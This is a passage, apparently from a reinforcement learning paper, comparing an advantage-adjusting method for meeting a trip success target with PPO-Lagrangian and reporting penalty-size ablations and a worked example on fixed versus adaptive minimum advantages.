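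After normalising the advantages, the method lowers them for trips that miss the target and adds 0.5 for trips that meet it. In the last fifth of training, an average of 75.4 per cent of its trips met the target over four runs, compared with 27.4 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian over three. Both were far below the goal of 99 per cent. The researchers tuned the method's settings on one of its four runs, which may slightly inflate its result.

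Penalties still had to be the right size. With one run at each setting, the success rate was 39.8 per cent when the multiplier was capped at 100, 79.7 per cent at 350 and 49.2 per cent at 1,000. Raising the bonus from 0.5 to 1, which is about one standard deviation of the normalised advantages, made the policy collapse.

This adaptive minimum would not fix the problem in the example with four failed attempts. The average size of the rewards is w/4, so the minimum shrinks with the penalty, apart from the constant ν. A fixed minimum of 0.1 would work, because the attempt that broke the rule would then have an advantage of −0.075 at a penalty of 0.01 and −0.75 at a penalty of 0.1, and would reach −1.73 only for penalties above about 0.23.
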